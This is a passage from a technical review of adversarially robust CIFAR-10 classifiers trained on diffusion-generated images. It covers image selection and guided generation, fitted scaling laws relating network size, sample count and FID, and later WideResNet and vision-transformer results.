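They compared this method with choosing images at random and with choosing those the classifier was least confident about. In a fourth method, guided generation, they fine-tuned DDPM to produce boundary images directly. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for a WRN-28-10.

| DDPM images used | Random | Least confident | Clustering | Guided generation |
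|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 53.1 |
| 100,000 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 200,000 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 57.4 |
| 1 million (all) | 58.4 | – | – | – |

Training on 200,000 randomly chosen images instead of the full million loses 4.2 points, and choosing them by clustering recovers 3.0 of those. The remaining 1.2 points are a noticeable loss, so Ghosh and colleagues are generous in describing the results as nearly identical with five to ten times less data. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, 200,000 images chosen by clustering do match the full million, at 75.3 against 75.2 percent under a smaller attack limit, but even 200,000 random images reached 74.0 percent.

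Clustering cut the total time, including generation, from 61.0 to 19.1 hours on one A100 GPU. Almost all of this saving came from training for 100 epochs instead of 400. In a run of 100 epochs, the chosen images give better results than the full million, which reaches only 55.9 percent, but the full million is ahead after 400 epochs.

The benefit might also be smaller with a stronger training recipe. Ghosh and colleagues' network reached only 49.2 percent without generated images, about five points less than others report for a WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues got 59.91 percent with 200,000 EDM images, more than Ghosh and colleagues got from all their DDPM images. So a better generator and recipe achieved more than careful selection from an older generator.

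### Guiding the generator

Selection has the drawback that one first has to generate all the images that one will discard. For guided generation, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned DDPM with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{DDPM}} + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}\,[\,d_2 - d_1\,]$$

The first term keeps the images realistic, and the second pushes them towards the space between two groups. Fine-tuning took 0.4 hours and generating 200,000 images took 0.8 hours, compared with 3.9 hours for the full million. The resulting images were about as useful as those chosen by clustering. Fine-tuning for too long made the images worse and less varied.

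Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, guided the generator towards images whose classes are easier to tell apart. They started from a toy problem with two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ. The generated data have their centres at cμ and −cμ, so a larger c means that the classes are further apart. With n real examples and an attack of size ε, they proved under certain conditions that the average error under attack is at most 0.1 percent if the number of generated examples ñ satisfies

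$$\tilde n \;\ge\; \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Doubling c therefore halves this number. In the paper's simulations, generated data with c = 1.5 gave better robust accuracy than data from the true distribution. So the most useful generator is not always the one that matches the real distribution, at least for a linear classifier in a toy problem.

For photographs, Ouyang and colleagues guided each sampling step with a contrastive loss that pulls an image's features towards those of a partner image and away from those of other images in the batch. They tested this with DDPM and DDIM, a faster way of sampling from the same kind of model. The table gives the average robust accuracy, in percent, over three runs of a WRN-28-10.

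| Generated images | DDIM | Guided DDIM | DDPM | Guided DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29 | 56.60 | 56.30 | 56.18 |
| 200,000 | 57.83 | 58.24 | 58.28 | 58.62 |
| 1 million | 59.85 | 59.99 | 59.03 | 59.74 |

The effect of guidance ranges from a loss of 0.12 points to a gain of 0.71, while repeated runs vary by 0.06 to 0.28. With 200,000 images, guidance helps about as much as using 1.4 times as many DDIM images or twice as many DDPM images. From 200,000 to one million images, the benefit shrinks for DDIM and grows for DDPM, so it is unclear whether guidance helps more with a larger pool.

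The two results seem to conflict, since images near a boundary helped in one study and images with clearly separated classes helped in the other. The toy problem may be a poor guide to photographs, where the gains from separation were small. Ghosh and colleagues also chose 60 percent of their 200,000 images at random, so their result doesn't show that a set made up mostly of boundary images would be best.

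### Would the savings hold with tens of millions of images?

These experiments on choosing and guiding used at most one million images, and nobody seems to have repeated them with tens of millions. The pool-size results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the gain at that scale. For a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs, 50 million images were only 0.48 points better than five million. If choosing the best five million of the 50 million recovered 70 percent of that difference, as clustering did with 200,000 DDPM images, the gain would be about 0.3 points, which is hard to tell from noise. At 1,600 epochs, choosing five million images out of 20 million could gain almost 0.6 points.

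Selecting images would save little computation at this scale, because one would still have to generate the whole pool and training would take as long as before. Guided generation could save more. Generating 50 million EDM images takes about 110 hours on four A100s, more than the 92 hours needed to train the network for 1,600 epochs. A guided generator that needed only five million images would save most of the 110 hours. However, the guided experiments used DDPM and DDIM, so the effect on EDM images is unknown.

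Boundary images may also become less valuable in larger sets. Ghosh and colleagues found that the best share of boundary images falls as the number of extra images rises. It was 60 percent for about 53,000 extra images of house numbers and 40 percent for 200,000 generated CIFAR-10 images. If this trend continues, the best selection of several million images would be close to a random one.

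## A fitted formula for sample count, network size and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size, the number of generated images and image quality together, and fitted formulas that predict the result from all three. One can use these formulas to estimate how much of a network's shortfall comes from too few images, from the network itself and from the generator.

### The training runs

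They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on seven sets of generated images. Five sets came from EDM, which they stopped after 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 sampling steps to get FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.82. The other two came from PFGM++ (FID 1.76), a newer type of model related to diffusion models, and from discriminator guidance, or DG (FID 1.65), which corrects a diffusion model's sampling with a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones.

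They trained every network with 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images from four of the sets (EDM with 7 and 20 steps, PFGM++ and DG), but stopped at 30 million for the other three. This took 232 runs, and one more used 300 million images from the three best generators. They followed Wang and colleagues' recipe, except that they included no original photographs in the batches.

Each run used every image once, apart from a few repeats. A run with five million images lasted 100 epochs in the usual count, and a run with 100 million lasted 2,000. Sample count therefore also sets training length, and ten times as many images take ten times as much computation. In the 2023 pool-size series, by contrast, every run lasted 400 epochs, and going from five to 50 million images gained 0.48 points. The formula below gives more than six points for the same increase, but most of that gain could come from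 the longer training, so the two results don't conflict.

### The formula, term by term

The formula predicts the TRADES loss, with β = 5, on the CIFAR-10 test set. Bartoldson and colleagues took the form of the equation from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how large language models should be for a given amount of training text, and added image quality. They call this version Approach 2:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

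$$B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images processed in training. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. The exponent β here is unrelated to the β in TRADES.

The first term is the loss due to the limited size of the network, and the second is the loss due to the limited number of samples. The first shrinks slowly towards zero as N grows, as does the second as the number of samples grows. A tenfold increase in samples reduces the second term to 59 percent of its previous value, since 10 to the power −0.23 is 0.59. Halving the second term takes about 20 times as many samples, and halving the first takes about 18 times as many parameters.

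The last term, E′, is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and samples. It rises with FID because ε is positive, so worse images raise this minimum loss. With perfect images (FID 0), it would be 0.48.

The negative ζ is less intuitive. It makes B′ larger for better images, so they start with a larger data term and gain more as their number grows. A tenfold increase from five million adds 6.7 points with DG images but 4.9 with the 7-step EDM images, which have an FID of 6.79. Below about 2.3 million samples, the formula wrongly predicts that DG images train a better network than perfect images would. The smallest runs behind the fit used five million samples, so the fit had no data in this range to correct the error.

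To convert a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their DG runs:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The line explains 98 percent of the variation among those runs. The accuracy is the one under PGD-40, so about a point above AutoAttack.

### A worked prediction

For a WRN-70-16 (N = 267 million) and DG images (FID = 1.65), the network term is 6.69 / 267,000,000^0.24 = 0.064. The floor E′ is 0.48 × 2.65^0.16 = 0.561, and B′ is 9.89 × 2.65^−0.28 = 7.53. Only the data term changes with D. The table gives the predicted accuracy under PGD in percent.

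| Samples | Data term | Loss | Accuracy | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.217 | 0.841 | 62.7 | – | inside the fitted range |
| 50 million | 0.128 | 0.752 | 69.4 | 6.7 | inside the fitted range |
| 500 million | 0.075 | 0.700 | 73.3 | 3.9 | extrapolated fivefold |
| 5 billion | 0.044 | 0.669 | 75.6 | 2.3 | extrapolated fiftyfold |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.625 | 78.9 | 3.3 | extrapolated |

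If the network is also unlimited, the loss falls to 0.561 and accuracy rises to 83.7 percent. Perfect images would raise accuracy further, to 89.8 percent.

At 50 million samples, the shortage of samples accounts for 9.6 points, the limited network for 4.8 and the imperfect images for 6.1. Improving all three would not remove the other 10.2 points. At 500 million samples, the shortage of samples accounts for 5.6 points, and image quality becomes the largest of the three factors. The formula has no sharp saturation point. Each tenfold increase in samples adds 59 percent as much as the previous one, until the gains are too small to distinguish from the noise between runs.

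The formula does reasonably well on runs outside the fit. For the 2023 record run, which processed 100 million images with an FID of 1.82, it predicts 70.5 percent under PGD, or about 69.5 under AutoAttack. The actual AutoAttack result was 70.69. Bartoldson and colleagues later trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million samples. The formula predicts about 72.6 percent under AutoAttack for that network, which reached 73.71. Both predictions are about a point too low, perhaps because both runs mixed in original photographs.

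It also comes close for the WRN-28-10 networks that Wang and colleagues trained with a pool of 20 million images, if one counts every image processed, repeats included:

| Epochs | Images processed | Predicted, PGD | Measured, PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 million | 64.0 | 64.65 |
| 1,600 | 80 million | 67.1 | 68.05 |
| 2,400 | 120 million | 67.9 | 68.43 |

The formula counts repeated images as new ones, which seems to be a good approximation when training uses each image only a few times. Between 1,600 and 2,400 epochs, the measured gain is only half the predicted gain. This could be an early sign that repeated images are starting to help less, but it could also be noise or a limit of the small network.

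### How far the prediction reaches beyond the data

The best combination in the fit is the largest network with 100 million DG images, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.73 and an accuracy of 71 percent. Almost everything above that accuracy is extrapolation, and the 90 percent limit depends on three separate steps.

A power law with a constant added fits the runs well, but other curves in N and D could agree with it up to 100 million samples and then flatten sooner or later. No generator in the study had an FID below 1.65, so the 6.1-point gap between DG images and perfect ones comes entirely from the shape of (1 + FID)^ε. An FID of zero also means only that two sets of images have the same average features and the same spread, not that their distributions are identical.

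The last step converts loss to accuracy using the straight line, which gives 100 percent accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and more than 100 percent below that. The true relationship must therefore bend somewhere. If it starts to bend above a loss of 0.48, the limit is lower than 89.8 percent.

The constants are also somewhat uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted them with the procedure of the Chinchilla study, which runs an optimizer called L-BFGS from many combinations of starting values, keeps the best result, and uses an error measure that gives less weight to outliers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the original language-model fit and found that its optimizer had stopped too early, that the published constants were rounded enough to bias the predictions, and that the confidence intervals were far too narrow. The Chinchilla study's main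 advice still held, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it under several further changes to the analysis. But *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the choice of starting values in this procedure is entirely heuristic.

Rounding also matters for the robustness formula. If β were 0.225 or 0.235 instead of 0.23, the prediction for five million samples would shift by more than a point. The rounded constants do reproduce the losses the paper lists for very large budgets, so the error there is small. Bartoldson and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

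### When poor images limit the benefit of more samples

Approach 2 fits badly when it includes the worst images, the 5-step set with an FID of 35.54. In that formula, better or worse images change the size of the data term, but enough samples always bring it to zero. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore tried another form, Approach 3, in which image quality limits how far the data term can fall:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \Big(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\Big)^{\beta} + E + \epsilon \ln(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

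The constants are A = 6.0, B = 7,000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04. As the number of samples D grows, B/D approaches zero and the middle term approaches (Q · FID)^κ. This limit is 0.069 for DG images, which lowers accuracy by about five points, and 0.43 for the 5-step images.

The two parts of the bracket are equal at a certain number of samples, and beyond that number image quality is a greater limit than the shortage of samples. The table gives this number for each set, calculated from the published constants.

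| Images | FID | Samples at which the two parts are equal |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | 0.3 million |
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 3.8 million |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 28 million |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 440 million |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | 1.0 billion |
| PFGM++ | 1.76 | 1.1 billion |
| DG | 1.65 | 1.3 billion |

Going from five million samples to an unlimited number would add only 0.4 points with the 5-step images, but more than 12 with DG images. These thresholds are rough, since a small change in κ moves the last three by a factor of two or three. Even so, they are well above the 120 million images that Wang and colleagues processed in their longest run. If Approach 3 is right, the limited quality of 20-step EDM images lowered every network's accuracy, but more samples should still have helped, so image quality does not explain why the gains disappeared between 20 and 50 million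 images.

For the same WRN-70-16 and DG images as before, the two formulas agree within the range of the data but differ beyond it. Accuracy is again measured under PGD and given in percent.

| Samples | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 62.7 | 61.9 |
| 50 million | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| 500 million | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| 5 billion | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| Unlimited | 78.9 | 74.4 |
| Unlimited, with an unlimited network | 83.7 | 78.7 |
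| The same with perfect images | 89.8 | 86.8 |

Up to 500 million samples, the formulas differ by at most 0.8 points, so the existing runs are barely enough to distinguish them. But after five billion DG images, a WRN-70-16 gains almost nothing more under Approach 3, while it could still gain more than three points under Approach 2. The often-quoted limit of 90 percent comes from Approach 2, and the limit under Approach 3 is about 87 percent.

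The paper describes the results of Approaches 2 and 3 as similar, which is fair for the losses it compares, at a budget of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs). For PFGM++ images at that budget, Approach 2 gives a loss of 0.61 (80 percent accuracy) and Approach 3 gives 0.63 (78.5 percent). Approach 1, which extends a plain power law with no floor on the loss, gives 0.50 (88 percent). The budget is about 50,000 times that of the 2023 record, so a disagreement of this size isn't surprising.

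Approach 3 has the advantage of fitting all seven image sets at once. However, three of its constants, A, B and κ, exactly match starting values used by the optimizer. The optimizer may have hardly moved them, which is plausible for B because an ordinary-sized step barely changes a number like 7,000. The fit may still be good, since the other constants can compensate, but the individual values are less reliable than those of Approach 2.

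### Dividing computation between network and samples

A larger network costs more per image, so for a fixed amount of computation one has to choose between parameters and samples. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the cost of a training step in forward passes, meaning single evaluations of the network. Each of the ten attack steps costs about two, and one evaluation of the unaltered image brings the attack to 21. Computing the TRADES loss and updating the weights costs another six. The total of 27 is nine times the cost of an ordinary training step. For their WideResNets, this gives

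$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

with an error of at most 1 percent. (The usual rule for language models is 6ND. The constant is so much larger partly because of the attack, and partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image.)

To find the best split, they fixed N × D and minimised the loss of Approach 2. At the minimum,

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

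Since α and β are nearly equal, the network term and the data term should be nearly equal too, which gives a simple test of any run. For the 2023 record, a WRN-70-16 that processed 100 million images, the network term is 0.064 and the data term is 0.107. By this rule, the network was too large for its data and would have needed around 800 million images.

The rule also gives the best network for a given budget:

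$$N^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The paper lists these exponents as 0.48 and 0.52, so network size and sample count should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, each should be roughly three times as large.

Approach 1 estimates the split without a formula for the loss. For each amount of computation, it records N and D for the run with the lowest loss so far, then fits a line to these values on logarithmic scales. With PFGM++ images, the exponents are 0.56 for network size and 0.43 for samples. With the 5-step images, they are 0.73 and 0.27, so when images are poor, most of any extra computation should go into a larger network.

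For the budget of the 2023 record, the published constants of Approach 2 give an optimum of about 93 million parameters and 290 million DG images. Bartoldson and colleagues chose a network with 79 million parameters, less than a third the size of the WRN-70-16. It beat the record by 0.9 points.

The formula predicts a smaller gain from the change of size than the measured gain. With DG images for both, it gives 71.2 percent for the optimum and 70.8 for the WRN-70-16, a difference of 0.4 points. The rest of the measured gain may come from better images or from chance. The optimum is quite flat, and Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the best size needs only about 10 percent more computation to reach the same loss. (The rounded constants give 14 percent.) The extra computation is often worthwhile because a smaller network takes less computation to use afterwards.

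A network larger than the optimum needs fewer samples but more computation. To match the loss of the 93-million-parameter network, the WRN-70-16 would need about 120 million images instead of 290 million, but 23 percent more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports a similar tradeoff in adversarially trained language models, where larger models learn robustness from fewer examples but use computation less efficiently. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), language models of different sizes were trained to detect spam under attack, and the computation needed to push the attack's success rate below 10 percent grew roughly as N to the power 0.6.

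### The small networks left out of the fit

The fits for both formulas exclude runs that combine a network under 100 million parameters, more than ten million samples and an FID below 10, because small networks underfit when they train on many good images. This removes 12 of the 40 runs with DG images, which Bartoldson and colleagues used to set the main constants of Approach 2.

They say they wanted a law for networks that aren't far too small for their data, since most published work uses networks that are too large. They also refitted Approach 2 with the excluded runs included. The constants change slightly, to A = 7.6, B = 9.70, E = 0.49, α = 0.25, β = 0.23, ε = 0.14 and ζ = −0.25. For the WRN-70-16 in the worked example, predictions for up to five billion samples change by at most about 0.2 points, and the limit with perfect images falls from 89.8 to 89.0 percent.

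The exclusion matters more for the question of whether large networks benefit more from additional images. Both formulas add a network term to a data term, so every network gains the same amount from the same increase in samples. In Approach 2, the WRN-70-16 leads the WRN-28-10 by 2.9 points at any sample count. The lead that Wang and colleagues measured grew from 2.19 to 3.52 points with larger pools and longer training. The formula is about right on average, but it can't represent a growing lead, and the fit excludes the runs most likely to show one. Small networks' underfitting is evidence that network size and sample count interact.

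Oddly, the network with 79 million parameters also falls in the excluded region, since it trained on far more than ten million good images. The formula therefore recommended a combination that was judged unsuitable for fitting it. That network still beat one more than three times its size, so its underfitting can't have been severe.

### An earlier fit with much lower returns

Debenedetti and colleagues had published a more pessimistic law a few months earlier, in which accuracy equals 50.86 times computation to the power 0.01. They divided their range of computation into 19 bins and fitted a curve to the most robust network in each. The curve explains 76 percent of the variation between the bins.

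One can't insert FLOPs directly into this law. The longest runs used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the published constants give roughly 80 percent for that amount, but the best network reached 60.14 percent. The law may use a larger unit of computation, and an exponent rounded to 0.01 also leaves room for error. The slope, about 1.4 points for ten times the computation, is still usable.

Under Approach 2, a tenfold increase from the same starting computation adds 3.6 points if one uses DG images and divides the computation well between network size and samples. Much of the difference is because Debenedetti and colleagues spent extra computation on larger networks, more attack steps and longer training, but not on a larger pool of images. In terms of the later formula, they were shrinking the network term while the supply of images stayed small. They noticed that returns were better with generated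 images than without, and recommended more work on extra data.

Their law also has no ceiling, whereas Approach 2 has one at every level of image quality. This makes no difference in the range they tested. It would matter at budgets large enough for the power law to exceed 100 percent, but the exponent is 0.01, so no one will ever reach them.

### Have later studies changed the exponents?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have refitted this formula for adversarially trained image classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with provable robustness, still cites the 2024 fit and its estimate that reaching the plateau near 90 percent would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That estimate assumes perfect images, for which Approach 2 gives 88.7 percent at 10³⁰ FLOPs, about a point below the limit. With DG images, the same amount of computation gives only 83 percent, and no amount would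 bring it to 90.

The closest thing to an independent check is a study of certified robustness, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. It reports experiments on subsets of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run used the same amount of computation. This separates the effect of the number of images from that of training length, which the runs of Bartoldson and colleagues do not do. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. More computation with the same data helped much less, and the gains levelled off.

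A constant gain per doubling differs from the power law above, in which each doubling adds 15 percent less than the one before. But according to the same paper, its line is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve, which starts flat near chance level and flattens again as accuracy approaches 100 percent. The two fits could describe different parts of one curve, because the subsets contained at most 50,000 photographs and the fit of Bartoldson and colleagues starts at five million generated images.

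The paper also offers an explanation for the straight line. The explanation assumes that a network is more likely to be right about a test image when the training set contains a similar one. The distance to the nearest training image shrinks as n to the power −1/d, where n is the number of images and d is the number of independent ways in which images vary. When d is large, this looks almost like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n. For CIFAR-10, d was measured at about 28, and at that rate it would take about 10³¹ images to bring the nearest neighbour within a distance of 1. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest image would then be robust, but no one could collect or generate that many images.

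*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also finds a logarithmic trend, this time in network size. Across a range of existing vision models, the success rate of attacks falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. These attacks include random changes, geometric masks and corrupted photographs, so the slope can't be compared with α. The fitted line would reach a success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters, so this trend must also flatten before then.

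## Results above 70 percent, and the limit set by the test

According to the fitted formula, the WRN-70-16 that set the 2023 record of 70.69 percent was too large for the 100 million images it processed. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a smaller network on more images, and then trained a larger one on five times as many. Two other groups also passed the record, but kept its 50 million EDM images and changed the network or the training signal. One of their runs reached 74.97 percent. The only higher AutoAttack score in the public ranking is 75.28 percent, which a stronger attack later lowered to 73.10 percent.

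### Runs with 300 million generated images

Bartoldson and colleagues drew on 100 million images from each of their three best generators for their new runs: EDM with 20 steps, PFGM++ and DG. The table compares these runs with the 2023 record. Computation is the number of parameters times the number of images processed, relative to the record. Robust accuracy is in percent.

| Network | Parameters | Images processed | Distinct generated images | Computation | Robust accuracy |
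|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (2023 record) | 267 million | 100 million | 40 million | 1 | 70.69 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 349 million | 300 million | 1.0 | 71.59 |
| WRN-82-16, generated images only | 316 million | 300 million | 300 million | 3.6 | 71.7 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 300 million | 6.9 | 73.71 |

(The 349 million for WRN-82-8 is the sample count that fits its budget. WRN-82-16 is the likely network for the third row by elimination, so that row is less certain.)

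The WRN-82-8 beat the record with the same amount of training computation, and it needs about 70 percent less computation to classify an image. Its clean accuracy was 93.11 percent, slightly below the record network's 93.25. Another new network matched the record's robust accuracy with 20 percent less training computation.

The run without original photographs used each of its 300 million images once. It was the first run of this kind to beat the record, so a network can pass 70 percent without repeated images or any photographs in its batches. (The generators themselves still learned from the 50,000 photographs.)

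Photographs may still help. The formula was fitted to runs without photographs, and it predicts about 71.7 percent for this run, almost exactly the measured result. The other three runs in the table all included photographs, and their measured accuracy is 1.1 to 1.4 points higher than predicted. If WRN-82-16 is the right network, photographs could add about a point, even though they made up only an eighth of the images in the two newer runs.

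### What five times as many samples bought

The WRN-94-16 scored 3.02 points above the 2023 record by processing five times as many images. It also had 37 percent more parameters, and its images came partly from better generators. Training it would take about three months on eight A100 GPUs at the speed Wang and colleagues reported for the WRN-70-16.

Most of the WRN-94-16's gain over the WRN-82-8 probably came from its size. The same 300 million images were available to both networks, and the WRN-94-16 gained 2.12 points with 4.6 times as many parameters and only 43 percent more samples. The comparison with the record instead suggests that most of the 3-point gain came from the additional samples, which account for roughly 2.4 points under the fitted formula.

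The 500 million samples also include repeated images. The run went through the EDM and DG images up to one and a half times each and the PFGM++ images up to twice, and it used each original photograph about 1,250 times. Measuring how much the 300 million distinct images contributed would require training the same network for as long on only 50 million. No one appears to have done this with a WideResNet, but there is a similar run with another type of network.

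### Transformers on the same 50 million images

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers on the EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. Their networks divide a CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. Each layer combines information from all the patches, whereas a convolutional layer combines only nearby pixels. Transformers usually need more training data than convolutional networks because their design assumes less about how images are organised. The best earlier transformer in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of only 57.58 percent.

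The runs in the next table all use the same pool of 50 million images. Accuracies are in percent, and the draws are calculated assuming a generated share of 0.8.

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Average draws per generated image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 1.6 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 1.6 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
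| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 4.8 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 1.6 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 8.0 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

(Another table in the paper gives the last result as 74.94.)

After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 leads the 2023 record by 0.62 points, although it needs only 56 percent as much computation per image. Some of this lead comes from tuning, since Wu and colleagues used β = 3 in TRADES and stronger label smoothing than Wang and colleagues. With Wang and colleagues' values for both settings, ViT-B/2 reached 71.07 percent, the same as Peng and colleagues' redesigned WideResNet.

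They also replaced the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with Lion. This change was essential for the transformer, which reached only 75.06 percent clean accuracy with SGD. It made little difference to a WRN-28-10, which reached 67.42 percent with Lion and 67.31 with SGD, so the optimizer alone doesn't explain why the transformer did better than a WideResNet.

Longer training helped much more than the change of network. Training ViT-B/2 for three times as many epochs added 1.21 points, and training ViT-L/2 for five times as many added 2.80. Hardly any of this gain can come from new images, because a run already uses about 40 million of the 50 million generated images in 2,000 epochs and nearly all of them in 6,000. The 10,000-epoch run draws each generated image eight times on average and uses each original photograph about 2,000 times. Wu and colleagues tested the last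 version of each network rather than choosing the best one, so these results include the effect of any overfitting.

The WRN-28-10 gained almost nothing from a pool larger than 20 million images or from training beyond 1,600 epochs. With longer training, the transformers gained much more from 50 million EDM images, so the images themselves did not limit robust accuracy to about 67 or 70 percent.

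The longest ViT-L/2 run can also substitute for the missing WideResNet experiment. Like the WRN-94-16, it processed 500 million images, but they came from a pool one sixth the size and were slightly worse. It still scored 1.26 points higher, so 300 million distinct images aren't necessary to reach 74 percent. Wu and colleagues expect that a larger pool would have improved ViT-L/2's result further, but they could not test this because the larger set was not public when they submitted their paper.

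They describe their conditions as less favourable than those of the WRN-94-16, partly because ViT-L/2 has fewer parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to computation here, because a transformer applies most of its weights to every one of the 256 patches. ViT-L/2 needs about 77 billion operations per image, compared with 39 billion for the WRN-70-16 and perhaps 53 billion for the WRN-94-16. It therefore used about 45 percent more computation per image than the WRN-94-16, which it beat.

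### How many photographs a transformer needs

Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images, training a ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs at each setting and measuring robust accuracy with PGD-40. Robust accuracy was 56.85 percent with photographs alone. It rose to 71.29 percent at a share of 0.5, 73.52 at 0.8 and 73.77 at 0.9, then fell to 73.56 with generated images alone.

For this network, photographs add at most about 0.2 points, which is within the usual noise. That is much less than the one-point gain suggested by comparing the WideResNet runs with the formula. The two estimates come from different networks, but the smaller one deserves more weight because the larger one depends on a prediction rather than a controlled experiment.

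The PGD-40 figures are useful only for comparing shares. At a share of 0.8, the network scored 73.52 percent on PGD-40 after 1,000 epochs, but its AutoAttack result after 2,000 epochs was 71.31 percent. Unless the longer training reduced robustness, PGD-40 overstates this transformer's robustness by more than two points, twice as much as for a typical WideResNet.

The rise in robust accuracy from a share of 0 to 0.9 also combines two effects, because a higher share means both more draws from the pool (from none to 45 million) and fewer repeats of the photographs. Even a share of 0.1, with five million draws, raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points.

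### Using the generator's features as well as its images

A generator can also help without supplying more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports further results for diffusion representation alignment (DRA), which aligns the classifier's features with the diffusion model's. The table gives robust accuracy in percent with and without DRA.

| Generated images | Network and epochs | Without DRA | With DRA | Gain |
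|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10, 200 | 55.27 | 57.71 | 2.44 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10, 400 | 63.35 | 64.09 | 0.74 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10, 2,400 | 67.31 | 67.86 | 0.55 |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2, 500 | 66.41 | 67.68 | 1.27 |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2, 2,000 | 71.31 | 72.03 | 0.72 |

The results with DRA are averages of three runs, which varied by 0.03 to 0.20 points. Most results without DRA come from single runs by other groups.

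The gain is about a third as large with a million generated images as with none. This may be because the images and the features partly convey the same information. Both come from an EDM model trained on the same 50,000 photographs, so a classifier that has seen many of its images has less left to learn from its features. The two networks also differ slightly in depth, but that is unlikely to account for so large a drop.

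It is less clear that the gain keeps shrinking beyond a million images. On the WRN-28-10 it falls from 0.74 to 0.55 points, a difference that could easily be noise. On ViT-B/2 it falls from 1.27 to 0.72, but the second run was also four times as long, and longer training may provide some of the same benefit as DRA. Higher accuracy also leaves less room for improvement. DRA removes 2.0 percent of the remaining errors with a million images and 2.5 percent with 50 million, so by this measure the gain doesn't shrink between those two settings.

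DRA brought ViT-B/2 within 0.14 points of ViT-L/2 at the same training length, with little extra compute. This suggests that 50 million images had not captured everything useful in the generator, because DRA should otherwise have added almost nothing. Tripling the epochs without DRA added 1.21 points but took three times the compute.

One explanation is that DRA and generated images affect the classifier in different ways. The same paper measures how many principal components of a WRN-28-10's features (the directions in which they vary most) are needed to keep 99 percent of its clean accuracy. The network needed 14 components with neither method, 11 with generated images, 42 with DRA and 15 with both. Generated images therefore concentrate the useful information in fewer directions, while DRA spreads it over more.

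The paper suggests from this measurement that image quality may not be the main reason generated images help, but the measurement alone is weak evidence for that. A network could use fewer directions because the images are easy to classify, and better images could still be better training data, as they were when Wang and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps.

A control experiment shows that the diffusion model's training matters. It replaced the diffusion model's features with those from a classifier that had the same design as the diffusion model's encoder and was trained on noisy images. Robust accuracy with one million images fell to 62.62 percent, 0.73 points below the result with no alignment. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator trained on far more data, gave 63.60 percent, less than the 64.09 percent from the small EDM model.

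ViT-B/2 reached 66.41 percent with 20 million images and 500 epochs, 4.9 points below the 71.31 percent it reached with 50 million images and longer training. The shorter run made about 20 million draws and the longer one about 80 million. On a WRN-28-10, the same fourfold increase in training length added 3.45 points with the pool fixed at 20 million images. If ViT-B/2 gains about as much, longer training accounts for most of the 4.9-point difference, and the extra 30 million images account for at most the rest.

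### The public ranking and an attack that AutoAttack missed

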